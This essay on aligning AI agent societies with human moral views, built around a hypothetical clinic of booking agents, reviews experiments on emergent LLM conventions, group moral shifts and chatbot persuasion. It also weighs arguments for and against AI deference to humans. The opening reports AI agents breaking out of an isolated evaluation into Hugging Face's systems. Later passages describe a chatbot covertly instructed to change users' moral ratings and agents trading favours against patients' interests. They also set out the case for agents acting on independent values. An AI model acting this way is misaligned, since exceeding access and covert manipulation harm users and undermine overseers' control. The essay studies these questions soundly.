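An agent society cut off from human advice can still affect people. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents in a supposedly isolated evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites the incident as a reason to trace how influence passes between connected systems.

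### Conventions that form without anyone's help

Laboratory experiments show more clearly what agents do when people leave them alone. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran the experiments behind Lee and colleagues' warning that unbiased agents can form a biased population. They usually used 24 agents. In each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. The pair gained points if their letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, but nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

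All four language models tested arrived at a convention in which every agent chose the same letter, three of them within 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement. Costa's claim that a society can develop its own norms is therefore realistic for simple conventions, even when the agents' only goal is to match their current partner.

The letters were equally good, so each should have won about equally often, but some won much more often than others. In some cases this happened even though agents with no memory showed no significant preference. Ashery and colleagues found the source by restricting the choice to two letters. Agents almost always repeated their choice after a success and switched after a failure. By the third encounter, however, they no longer treated the letters alike. In one comparison, agents with a particular history of two failures chose M 85% of the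 time, while agents with the same history but the letters swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. Repeated encounters then turned this asymmetry into a shared preference.

A clinic that tested each booking agent separately could miss this kind of bias. Suppose every new agent treats appointment requests from both communities alike, but reacts slightly differently to a failed trade with an agent from community B. After many trades, the agents might settle on a practice that disadvantages B's patients, even though none started with a preference. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment used arbitrary letters and nobody was worse off when the agents settled on one.

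Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always chose a rival letter. Once there were enough of these agents, the rest of the population switched to that letter. A letter the population tended to favour took a larger minority to overturn than one it tended to reject. People might use such a minority to correct a society's conventions, but someone with worse intentions could also use one.

### Moral judgments in groups

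Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025), in *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, directly tested whether discussion changes moral judgments. They gave six language models moral dilemmas in which breaking a moral rule would produce more welfare overall. Each model first worked alone, rating how acceptable the act was on a scale from 1 to 7. Two or three copies of the same model then discussed the dilemma for six rounds and gave new ratings.

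Groups were more willing than single models to accept direct harm to one person for the benefit of others, as in pushing someone to his death to save five people. In these personal dilemmas, discussion raised the odds of a higher acceptability rating by about 80%. Ratings did not change significantly in impersonal dilemmas, where the harm is indirect, as when someone flips a switch. All six models shifted overall, though GPT-4.1 did so only in groups of three.

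Human groups shift in the same direction, apparently because discussion makes people more sensitive to consequences. The models shifted for more varied reasons. GPT-4.1 groups became more willing to break a rule when doing so had the best consequences. Llama 3.3 groups became more favourable even to some choices with worse overall outcomes. Someone who saw only the final ratings might wrongly conclude that the models were deliberating as people do.

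Keshmirian and colleagues found this effect after a single conversation, with no retraining. How an agent judges alone is therefore an unreliable guide to how it will judge with others. The effect may be small for the booking agents, because giving one patient a later appointment is more like an impersonal dilemma than a personal one.

The outcome of a discussion can also depend on its format. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from a Reddit community, chosen because human commenters disagreed most about them. The models debated for up to four rounds, either answering at the same time or taking turns.

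When two models answered at the same time, they agreed immediately in 53% to 66% of cases. When they didn't, GPT-4.1 rarely gave way:

| Pair, answering at the same time | Share of cases in which each changed its first verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4.1 3.1%, Claude 28.2% |
| GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash | GPT-4.1 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |

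When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 was much more likely to follow a verdict another model had already given. The same model could dominate a debate or conform to it, depending on which model spoke first. Before any discussion, GPT-4.1 cleared the person who had posted the story in 79% to 85% of cases, while Gemini did so in only about half. If the clinic's agents ran on different models and debated the Thursday trade, their collective verdict could depend on the speaking order a programmer happened to choose.

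In debates that ended in agreement, the models also came to cite more of the same values. One model may have persuaded the other, or may only have supplied the vocabulary for their shared verdict. Either way, we can't tell whether the verdict was any closer to human views, because Sachdeva and van Nuenen deliberately chose cases without a human consensus.

Testing whether discussion moves agents away from people requires cases on which people largely agree. The Thursday slot could not be one of them, because it divides communities A and B. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026) uses 100 cases, each with nearly unanimous judgments from more than 45 people, and takes the agents' majority vote as the group's verdict. It also compares the group's answers with those of the underlying model on its own, which helps separate the effect of discussion from the model's existing views.

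## What the human moral point of view is, and how it varies

Few of the clinic's decisions have an answer that nearly everyone accepts, and even a single patient may give different answers depending on the question. Anyone who says the booking agents are aligned with human views therefore has to specify which views.

Researchers often leave unclear what the human moral point of view is. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reviewed 172 papers on value alignment, the effort to make artificial agents act according to human values. They found that definitions varied widely and were often shallow, and some papers had none. Some researchers take alignment to mean coordinating the agent's objectives with a person's, while others define it by preferences among norms.

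### Five possible targets

Suppose the clinic wants its agents to follow the views of people like Nadia, one of its patients. A Friday slot becomes free, and five patients could use it. Which of them gets it depends on what the agents consult:

| Target | What it is | Who gets the slot |
|---|---|---|
| Nadia's preference | what she wants or would choose, for whatever reason | Nadia, who has an earache |
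| Her judgment of the case | her verdict on this particular choice | a feverish child she can hear crying in the waiting room |
| Her considered judgment | the verdict she would keep after learning the facts and thinking them over | a quiet man with chest pain, who has the highest severity score |
| The social norm in force | the rule patients expect one another to follow | a student with a rash, who asked first |
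| The law | the rule an authority has enacted | a woman who left hospital yesterday, because a statute (invented here) requires clinics to see such patients within two days |

Preferences are the easiest of these to collect, and developers often train models on them. Julia Li's *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (2026) questions the common assumption that a machine aligned with people's preferences is also aligned with their values. Nadia can want the slot and still believe that somebody else should have it. An agent that only observed which appointments patients accept would learn that people like early ones, but very little about fairness.

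Judgments of cases are closer to what Costa means by a moral point of view, but they depend on exactly what people are asked. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, asked 1,002 US adults about a runaway train that will kill four miners unless someone diverts it towards one. Eighty-nine said both that diverting it was impermissible and that it should be done. Chen and Xie suggest that in a tragic dilemma people may feel obliged to save lives while still thinking that killing is wrong. An agent that learned from the answers about permissibility would learn a stricter standard than one that learned from the answers about what should be done.

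Considered judgments remove some of this noise. The philosopher John Rawls gave more weight to judgments that people make calmly and without standing to gain from the answer, which would exclude Nadia's verdict on her own earache. But nobody has a record of what Nadia would think after reflection, so the agents or their designers would have to predict it, and they could easily mistake their own opinion for hers. Reflection also might not bring communities A and B closer together.

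A social norm can persist after people stop believing in it. Suppose most members of community A privately come to think that the sickest patient should be treated first, but each assumes that the others still want patients treated in the order they queued. They will keep complaining about queue-jumpers, so an agent that learned from complaints would enforce a rule that most of them no longer support.

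Law has the advantage that anyone can look it up. But no statute is likely to settle whether a rash or an earache should take priority, and, as Kelsen stressed, a valid law can have any content.

Most experiments on how people judge machines, or how people change their minds after talking to them, measure judgments about particular cases, usually artificial ones. They provide much less information about what people would think after reflection.

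### Disagreement within and between cultures

The best-known attempt to map moral disagreement about machines is the Moral Machine, an online experiment that Edmond Awad and colleagues published in 2018. Visitors saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill. The groups differed in traits such as size, age, sex and social status. People in 233 countries and territories made about 40 million choices. They tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old. The strength of these preferences varied by region. For example, the preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia.

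The participants were volunteers who had come across the website, so they did not represent their countries. Critics also objected to the forced choice, because a visitor who thought that cars should ignore sex and social status could not say so. In 2020, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray let people choose to treat both sides equally, and most did so when the sides differed in traits like these. A clinic could make a similar mistake by asking patients only whether a slot should go to the first in line or the sickest, since some patients might prefer to draw lots.

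Awad and colleagues also compared answers to trolley problems from about 70,000 people in 42 countries. In these problems, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one. In every country, people found it more acceptable to divert the trolley with a switch than to stop it by pushing a man off a footbridge. But countries differed considerably in how acceptable people found each act. Communities A and B might similarly agree that pneumonia is a better reason than a rash for seeing someone early, but disagree about how ill a patient must be to jump the queue.

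People within one country disagree too. In Chen and Xie's US sample, 67% thought it permissible to divert the train, so an agent that assumed every American thinks so would be wrong about one person in three. Community B's view may likewise not be shared by all its patients. If the agents assume that each of them believes in treating the sickest first, they are judging individuals by an assigned identity, which is how Costa describes prejudice.

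Each of the newer experiments covers one place, such as the United States, Hong Kong or Japan, and they use different tasks, so their results do not show how these populations differ. Chen and Xie call for replications in other countries. Li quotes Khan and colleagues (2025), who warn that "narrow experiments and a selective assessment of evidence" can give an incomplete picture of how well language models fit different cultures.

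Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that the leading alignment methods provide neither enough evidence nor enough political legitimacy for taking sides where people reasonably disagree. More data on who believes what would not settle whose side the agents should take.

### Do people hold machines to human standards?

Nadia might also want a booking agent to follow a different rule from the one she expects of a receptionist. In 2015, Bertram Malle and colleagues tested for such differences in two experiments with 316 participants, who read the story of the runaway mine train with either a human or a robot at the switch. According to *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one miner to save four, and they judged the human less severely than the robot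 for doing nothing.

Later work separated what people think an agent should do from how much they blame it afterwards, and often found that people blame humans and artificial agents differently. In three studies, Malle and Scheutz (*Which Robot Am I Thinking About*) found that people blamed a robot more for inaction than for action, but did the reverse for a human. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (*AI in the Sky*) found that in a national security dilemma, people applied the same norms to humans and artificial agents but still blamed them to different degrees. Chen and Xie report that Malle and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 from thirteen studies.

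One explanation is that people judge machines by outcomes and humans more by their intentions. *Why people judge humans differently from machines* attributes this conclusion to a project with more than 80 randomized experiments. But people do not always want machines to maximize good outcomes. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments with 3,752 participants, some of whom judged a robot's choice of whom to rescue after an accident. They thought better of a robot that rescued one innocent victim than of one that rescued two people to blame for the accident. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, a study of people in the United States, Japan and Germany, describes the findings on blame as mixed and strongly dependent on context.

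Markus Kneer and Juri Viehoff (2025) report the finding closest to the clinic's problem. As Chen and Xie summarize it, people deciding how to allocate scarce resources wanted AI agents to put fairness ahead of the greatest total welfare more often than they wanted humans to. Nadia might therefore be glad when a receptionist makes an exception for a very ill patient, but want the software to treat everyone alike. If so, her view of how slots should be allocated would depend on whether a person or the software allocates them.

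Chen and Xie's own experiment also included the engineers who program the robot. Each participant read one of four versions of the train story. In three, the actor at the switch was a repairman, a robot, or a robot that the company's engineers had programmed. In the fourth, participants judged the engineers for how they programmed the robot.

| Whom participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | The train should be diverted |
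|---|---|---|
| repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| robot, described as programmed by engineers | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| engineers who programmed the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Participants judged the repairman and the robot about equally. Mentioning the engineers lowered approval of the robot by 9 to 10 percentage points, although the robot acted the same way. Chen and Xie conclude that people apply stricter, more rule-based standards when they can see the human design behind a machine.

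The evidence is weaker for the engineers themselves. Support for the sacrifice was about 8 points lower for them than for the repairman on both questions, but these differences fell just short of conventional statistical significance. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence that mentioning programmers affects people's judgments than that people hold programmers to a separate standard.

Participants may have objected to turning a tragic exception into a standing rule, or to letting a machine decide at all. The clinic would need to know which, because it could let staff review unusual cases if patients dislike fixed rules, but a better rule will not satisfy patients who think software should not choose between them. The description also left out whether the engineers had written explicit rules or trained the robot on data, which is how most current agents learn.

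How people treat artificial agents is a poor guide to the standards they hold those agents to. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of psychological and behavioural responses* found that people behave less generously and less morally towards artificial agents than towards other people. If the booking agents inferred human norms from how patients treat them, they might conclude that people are more tolerant of lying about symptoms than people really are.

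### How machines change moral judgments

Patients' views may also change because of what the agents tell them. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked ChatGPT several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. They showed US residents one of these answers before asking them to judge a trolley problem. They recruited 1,851 people and analysed the responses of the 767 who could later identify both the adviser and the advice.

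In the footbridge version, 63% of participants who read ChatGPT's advice to push the man thought that pushing him was right, compared with 25% of those who read its advice against it. The effect was similar when the researchers attributed the same text to a "moral advisor". Participants also underestimated how much the advice had affected them. 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it, but the judgments they said they would have made still depended on which advice they had read.

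The chatbot's arguments were apparently not what persuaded them. In a follow-up experiment from May 2023 with 1,269 participants, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, removed the reasons from some of the answers:

| Advice from ChatGPT | Thought pushing right when advised to push | Thought pushing right when advised not to |
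|---|---|---|
| with an argument | 70% | 27% |
| without an argument | 77% | 23% |

The argument made no statistically significant difference. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice as a way out. If so, the participants did not reach their new judgments by weighing reasons, and those judgments do not count as considered judgments.

Patients who have spent years in queues may be harder to influence than people judging runaway trolleys, since few people have a settled opinion about trolleys. Some evidence supports this. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, asked 130 younger and older adults to judge the switch and footbridge dilemmas, then showed them an argument from ChatGPT for the opposite view. About 32% reversed their verdict on the switch and 37% on the footbridge. Those who were less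 confident initially were more likely to change their minds, while general trust in AI made no clear difference. The study had no group that answered twice without a counterargument, so some people might have reversed their verdict just because they were answering again. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, found that some decisions were hard to influence with ChatGPT's advice, particularly those based on negative emotions.

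Two 2026 experiments tested whether such changes last. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built one chatbot that argued from moral rules and another that argued from overall consequences. Their 124 participants judged 20 dilemmas alone, discussed them with one of the chatbots a week later, and judged them alone again after two more weeks. The researchers used these judgements to estimate separately how strongly each person favoured following moral rules and how strongly they favoured the best overall outcome.

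Each chatbot strengthened the leaning it argued for and left the other one unchanged. Right after the discussions, the two groups differed by about 0.9 standard deviations in their leaning towards rules and almost 1.0 in their leaning towards outcomes. Two weeks later, the differences were still about 0.5 and 0.7. The experiment had no comparison group without a chatbot, but repeated practice alone can't easily explain why the two groups changed in different ways. But participants saw the same dilemmas every time, so some may have remembered what they had decided with the chatbot. Remembering those decisions would be a smaller change than the "deep internalization" that Lyu and colleagues propose.

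In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate the immorality of everyday wrongs, such as a manager promoting a poorly performing relative, on a nine-point scale. The participants then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and others with a neutral chatbot. Forty-seven returned about two weeks later. Where the chatbot argued for leniency, their average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and was 6.8 at the follow-up. Where it argued for stricter judgment, the average among the 26 people analysed rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and was 4.7 at the follow-up.

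The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, because it argued for leniency after a high rating and for strictness after a low one. Extreme ratings tend to become less extreme when people rate again, even without persuasion. The acts in the neutral condition started with average ratings near the middle, so they are an imperfect comparison. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this tendency as the explanation. They also infer that participants didn't notice the manipulation, but their only evidence is that participants found both chatbots about equally likable and convincing.

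Unlike the booking agents, these chatbots were instructed to persuade. But suppose that whenever a patient loses a slot, her agent explains that the other patient's agent had earned a favour. After a year of such messages, patients may see favours as a normal reason for waiting, though nobody has tested this. The clinic might then find that its patients approve of the practice.

### What models call right, predict and choose

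The agents could learn what patients think and still act on something else. Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas*, compared what language models call right, what they predict people will do, and what they choose themselves. In each of their scenarios, someone witnesses a crime. The crimes ranged from minor to critical, for instance from shoving someone in a hallway to beating a person who then needs hospital care. The culprit was a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a family member. Six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered one of three questions about each scenario:

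- Is it right to report it?
- Do people report it?
- Do you report it?

The researchers used 1,296 prompts, each requiring a yes-or-no answer and a reason. On average, the models called reporting right in more than 90% of cases and chose to report in more than 90%. They predicted that people report only about half the time, and less often when the culprit is closer to the witness. The models' reasons for these predictions also contained more words about loyalty.

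Kim and colleagues conclude that the models represent the pull of loyalty but do not act on it. This may not be misalignment, because the second question was about what people do, and people often fail to do what they think is right. A witness may believe she should report her brother and keep quiet anyway. A model that chooses to report could therefore match people's moral judgments but not their behaviour.

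A better objection, from Kim and colleagues, is that many people, especially in cultures that emphasize duties to family, may think loyalty is sometimes the right choice. Models that almost always favour reporting could then reflect one moral tradition more than others.

The study can't establish how accurate the models' predictions were. Four annotators judged 80 of the scenarios, and their answers correlated well with the predictions. But the annotators judged whether someone should report the crime, not whether people actually do. All four agreed in only 61% of cases.

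The gap also depends on the model. In a test of four variants of the open model OLMo, one called reporting right in 84% of cases, predicted that people would report in 11%, and chose to report in 53%. Another predicted that people would report in more cases than it called reporting right. Wording may matter too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Sachdeva, 2026) collected 129,156 verdicts from four models on everyday conflicts and found that small cues in the narrator's account changed whom the models blamed. So a yes-or-no answer to one version of a scenario is limited evidence of how a model would act in an actual case.

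### Why accurate prediction may not change conduct

An agent's prediction tells it how people will respond to an action. Whether that affects its choice depends on how much weight the agent gives to their response. In a simple model, the agent picks the action with the highest score:

```
score = value to the agent + w × predicted share of patients who approve
```

Suppose that repaying a favour is worth 10 points to a booking agent and 20% of patients would approve, while giving the slot to the sickest patient is worth 4 points and 70% would approve. If w, the weight on approval, is 0, the agent repays the favour (10 against 4). If w is 20, it helps the sickest patient (18 against 14). It switches when w exceeds 12. The predictions of approval are the same whatever w is, so making them more accurate would not bring the agent's choice closer to the one most patients approve of.

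Training can lead an agent to give approval a low weight without anyone intending it. If developers reward the agent for accurate forecasts in one set of exercises and for filling appointments in another, it may learn both skills and never connect them. An agent that gives approval a high weight still has to know whose approval counts, since A and B may object to opposite choices. It may also have good reason to ignore some predictions, such as a prediction that patients would applaud a rule putting foreigners last.

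### Agreement that the agents helped to produce

Suppose the clinic surveys its patients after a year and finds that most of them approve of how the agents assign slots. This supports the claim that the agents are aligned only if such a result would have been less likely with misaligned agents. Influence on the patients removes much of that difference. The following probabilities are invented:

| | Patients approve if the agents are aligned | Patients approve if they are misaligned | Chance of alignment after approval, starting from 50% |
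|---|---|---|---|
| agents had no influence on patients' views | 90% | 30% | 75% |
| agents shaped patients' views | 90% | 80% | about 53% |

In the first experiment by Krügel and colleagues, 63% of the people whom ChatGPT advised to push the man off the footbridge agreed with it, as did 75% of those it advised not to push him. Most people in each group agreed with the chatbot even though it gave the two groups opposite advice, so their agreement doesn't show that both answers matched what people thought beforehand.

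Agents' influence does not necessarily make people's moral views worse. An agent might point out that severity scores underrate chronic pain, and a patient who checks this and changes her mind has improved her judgment. To distinguish such cases from mere influence, the clinic would need to know whether patients can give reasons for their new view and whether they keep it after hearing the best case against it. Asking patients whether the agents influenced them would not be enough, since Krügel and colleagues found that people misjudge this.

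The clinic could also record patients' views before the agents start work, or survey people who have never used one. The second option may get harder over time. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly ChatGPT users, so a patient who has never used a booking agent may already have discussed fairness with a similar model.

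## Agreement with human judgments, deference to them, and being right

Even agents that never influenced their patients could share a mistake with them. If most of the clinic's patients think that chronic pain can always wait, and the booking agents also treat it that way, the agents will do well in any approval survey even though patients in chronic pain will wait longer than they should.

### Four standards for an agent society

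Someone who wants the agents' morality to be aligned with human views could be asking for any of these:

- agreement: the agents reach the same verdicts as people;
- deference: the agents act on people's verdicts, whatever they would have concluded themselves;
- acceptability: the people affected could accept the agents' norms if they were well informed and had a real alternative;
- correctness: the agents' norms are right.

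Suppose the agents would weigh chronic pain as heavily as sudden pain if left to themselves, but the manager tells them to follow the majority of patients. If they obey, they defer to the majority without agreeing with it. If the clinic retrains them until they share the majority's opinion, they also agree with it. Neither obedience nor retraining gives someone who has been in pain for six years a reason to accept the rule. And if most patients underestimate how bad chronic pain is, the rule may be wrong however many people support it.

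Until the 1960s, many hospitals in the American South turned Black patients away or put them in separate wards. The Hill–Burton Act of 1946, which helped pay for new hospitals, allowed separate facilities for different races, and most white people in the region accepted segregation. A booking system trained on the judgments of managers at a typical Southern hospital in 1950 would have agreed with them and deferred to them while refusing sick people a bed because of their race. The patients it excluded did not accept this. In 1962, Black doctors, dentists and patients in Greensboro, North Carolina, sued two local hospitals, and a federal appeals court ruled in their favour the next year.

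This error was common among the people who ran the hospitals but much less common among the people they excluded. A survey that included Black patients would have recorded their dissent, but where they were a minority, the majority verdict could have stayed the same. Agreement with the majority therefore gives minorities little protection.

### Is there anything to be right about?

The agents' norms can be correct only if something makes moral views right or wrong. Philosophers disagree about what that could be.

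The disagreement between communities A and B does not prove moral relativism, the view that a moral judgment is true or false only relative to a standard, and that different groups can have different standards. People also disagree about questions that have a single answer, such as how a disease spreads. Some moral disagreements depend on factual ones. Community A might insist on the queue because its members think patients exaggerate their symptoms, and might accept "the sickest first" if the clinic had a reliable test. To infer relativism from disagreement, one needs a further premise, such as that some disagreements would remain even if everyone were fully informed and thought clearly, and that nothing beyond the parties' own standards could then settle them.

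Gilbert Harman argued for relativism differently in *Moral Relativism Defended* (1975). He held that when we say someone morally ought to do something, we assume they have a reason to do it that comes from an implicit agreement they share with us. He imagined beings from outer space who don't care about human life at all. We would resist them and regard them as terrible enemies, but he thought it would be odd to say that they ought not to harm us.

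An agent society with no commitment to people would be in a similar position. On Harman's view, patients could switch the agents off, but it would be odd to say the agents ought to have respected the queue. The patients could still say the manager ought to have made the agents respect it, because the manager shares the patients' agreement. Relativism also doesn't imply that agents should defer to the local community. "Follow the rules of the people you work for" is itself a moral rule, and a relativist can't treat it as binding on everyone.

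Moral realists hold that some moral judgments are true regardless of what any person or group thinks. Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) equates what is morally right with what would be rational if everyone's interests counted equally and we had full information about them. On this account, the rule about chronic pain is right or wrong because of what it does to patients' lives, and both the majority and the agents can be mistaken about that. Human judgments are then evidence about what is right, and they are better evidence when people know the facts and have nothing to gain from the answer.

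Constructivists hold that a moral principle is correct if it follows from a suitable procedure or standpoint. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls asks which principles people would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own place in society. He designed the test for a society's basic institutions, but one can also apply it to the clinic. Someone who didn't know whether she would be healthy or chronically ill, or whether her agent would be owed any favours, would probably reject a rule that let favours decide who waits. On this view, the patients' answers to a survey would matter much less.

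According to Sharon Street's constructivism, a person's reasons for action depend on what follows from their own values and the facts. Two beings with different values could therefore reach different conclusions without either being mistaken. If the booking agents have values at all, they might have good reason to keep trading favours, while the patients have good reason to stop them.

Street also raised a problem for realists in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection strongly influenced what humans value. If selection had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be a remarkable coincidence if our values were true. If realists reply that selection favoured people who could detect moral truths, they need to explain why this is a better scientific explanation than the simpler theory that certain values helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. A similar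 problem arises for agents that developers train on human approval, because the training rewards judgments that people like, whether or not they are true.

### Are fixed moral rules the wrong target?

Sornette, Lera and Wu (2026) argue in *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* that designers have no universal morality to build into a language model, beyond a basic requirement to limit suffering and keep society viable. They compare morality to an operating system that suits particular conditions. For example, people in some societies that faced chronic scarcity abandoned or killed the elderly to save resources, and considered this necessary or even virtuous. During the COVID-19 pandemic, liberal democracies that had treated privacy and free movement as core values quickly accepted contact tracing and lockdowns.

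These examples show that a fixed list of rules can become outdated, but they don't show that the underlying principles changed. Someone who had always weighed privacy against lives would also have changed their mind about contact tracing when the pandemic began. And a practice that helped a group survive may still have wronged the people it killed.

Sornette and colleagues treat suffering as more than a convention because the capacity for it is biological. This gives them a basis for criticizing a society's norms that a thorough relativist would lack. They conclude that safety depends more on governing power, resources and the amplifying effects of AI than on encoding static rules. But deciding which uses of power are harmful enough to restrict also requires moral judgment. Their argument gives the clinic a good reason to let the agents' rules change, for instance when an epidemic starts,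 but it doesn't establish which changes to make.

### Fair principles and idealized views

Another response to disagreement is to look for fair principles that people would endorse on reflection despite their different moral beliefs. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that this is the main task for theorists, rather than identifying the "true" moral principles. Gabriel distinguishes aligning AI with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, and favours a principle-based approach that combines these elements systematically.

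Communities A and B could then cooperate without settling which of them is right. Both might endorse a rule that urgent cases go first, everyone else goes in order of request, and nobody is overtaken more than three times. But people can also disagree about fairness. A white hospital manager in 1950 might have reflected on segregated wards and endorsed them. If the principles need everyone's endorsement, he can block a ban on segregation. If they don't, someone has to give a moral reason why his objection doesn't count.

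Much therefore depends on what counts as reflection. Rawls described a method in which people adjust their principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. At the clinic, it might go like this:

1. A member of community A believes that whoever asked first should go first.
2. She considers a patient with pneumonia who asked after someone with a rash, and judges that the patient with pneumonia should go first.
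3. She revises her principle, so that order of request decides unless waiting would cause serious harm.
4. She then considers chronic pain and has to decide whether years of it count as serious harm.

Someone from community B might start with "the sickest first", notice that a mildly ill patient could wait forever, and add a limit on waiting. The two would now agree about pneumonia and endless waits, but they might still disagree about a moderate fever. Reflection can reduce a disagreement without removing it, and the views people reach may depend on the views they started with.

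Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) applies a similar idea to humanity as a whole. It proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish to be, wherever those idealized wishes converge. An agent that followed idealized views might have rejected segregated wards in 1950, at least where support for them was based on false beliefs about race.

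As with Nadia's considered judgment, the agents would have to predict these idealized views and could mistake their own opinion for them. The clinic could give some patients good information about chronic pain, let them discuss it with people who have it, and check whether their views change as the agents predicted. This would test one of the agents' predictions, but it wouldn't show that the patients' informed views were correct.

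### The argument for deference

While people are still uncertain about moral questions, the agents have to act on somebody's judgment. The argument for acting on human judgment goes as follows:

1. Nobody has verified that the agents judge moral questions at least as well as people do.
2. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so one error can affect many decisions.
3. Humans bear the consequences.
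4. People who bear the consequences of a decision have standing to decide how it is made.
5. Therefore, when the agents' moral judgment conflicts with that of the people affected, the agents should act on the people's judgment.

An opponent can reply that nobody has verified human moral judgment either, and the segregated hospitals show how badly it can fail. But people know a good deal about how human judgment fails, and they have courts, elections and a free press to expose some of the failures. They have much less experience with the moral errors of artificial agents. In the experiments described earlier, models changed their verdicts with the speaking order or with small cues in a story, which is a reason for caution.

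Invented numbers can illustrate the danger of shared errors. Suppose 100 clinics each have a receptionist, and each receptionist independently has a 10% chance of adopting a harmful rule. On average, 10 clinics will have such a rule, and the chance that more than 20 do is less than one in a thousand. Now suppose one model runs the bookings at all 100 clinics and has a 5% chance of adopting a harmful rule. The average falls to 5 clinics, but there is a 5% chance that all 100 have the rule, which would leave no unaffected clinic for comparison.

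Human errors spread too, as they did among the southern hospitals. A defender of deference can answer that human societies usually contain dissenters, such as the people who sued in Greensboro, while a population of identical agents may not contain any.

More accurate agents would weaken the first premise but not the premise about standing. A patient may refuse an operation even if her doctor is right to recommend it, and for the same reason she may want a say in how the clinic treats her even if the agents judge better than she does.

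But standing belongs to the people affected, so it doesn't justify deferring to a majority about how to treat a minority. Most decisions at the clinic also affect several people who want the same slot. Their standing supports giving them all a say in the procedure for allocating slots, but it doesn't determine who should get that slot.

### The argument against deference

The opposing argument has five steps too:

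1. Human moral views can be seriously unjust.
2. Agents that always defer will put unjust views into practice.
3. Deference can also keep those views in place.
4. Agents with an independent view could help to correct them.
5. Therefore, agents should not always defer.

The history of segregation supports the first step. On the second, people who must carry out an unjust rule sometimes refuse or quietly make exceptions, while perfectly deferential agents would apply it every time. The best reply is that the same discretion lets people ignore just rules. A receptionist with the discretion to ignore segregation in 1960 could also have ignored the court's 1964 ruling against it.

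Deference could keep people's views from changing through a feedback loop. The agents learn from this year's verdicts and apply them to every booking. Patients get used to the results, and next year's verdicts reflect this. A defender of deference can answer that agents should follow people's current, informed judgments, not an old record. That would help, but the agents may also influence current judgments, as the chatbot experiments suggest. The clinic could reduce this risk by leaving some bookings to its staff, so that patients still see alternatives.

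The fourth step needs more than the claim that agents are sometimes right when people are wrong. Suppose the agents and the staff disagree about 100 bookings, with one right answer each time. The agents are right in 40 cases and the staff in 60. If the agents simply follow their own view, the number of right decisions falls from 60 to 40. If they raise an objection and leave the decision to the staff, the result depends on how well the staff can judge objections. Suppose the staff accept 80% of the good objections and 20% of the bad ones:

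| | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| agents stay silent and defer | 60 |
| agents act on their own view | 40 |
| agents object, and staff decide | 80 |

The last figure comes from the 48 cases where the staff were right and rejected the objection, plus the 32 where they were wrong and accepted it. Agents can therefore be useful critics even when they are wrong more often than the people they criticize. If the staff couldn't tell good objections from bad ones and accepted half of each, only 50 decisions would be right, fewer than if the agents had stayed silent.

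This keeps much of what both arguments support, because the agents act as they are told but still say when they disagree. It doesn't help when the staff ignore good objections, as the managers of segregated hospitals probably would have. In a clear case of injustice, an agent could decline to take part and say why. That is less dangerous than secretly changing the bookings, because people can see the refusal and overrule it if the agent is mistaken.

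### A moral perspective that is not human

In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Seyed Gudmunsen (2023) makes a more ambitious case for independent agents. People correct their individual biases by comparing views with others. But Gudmunsen likens asking more humans to correct a bias that all humans share to drying yourself with a wet towel. An artificial agent with its own values could provide an outside point of comparison.

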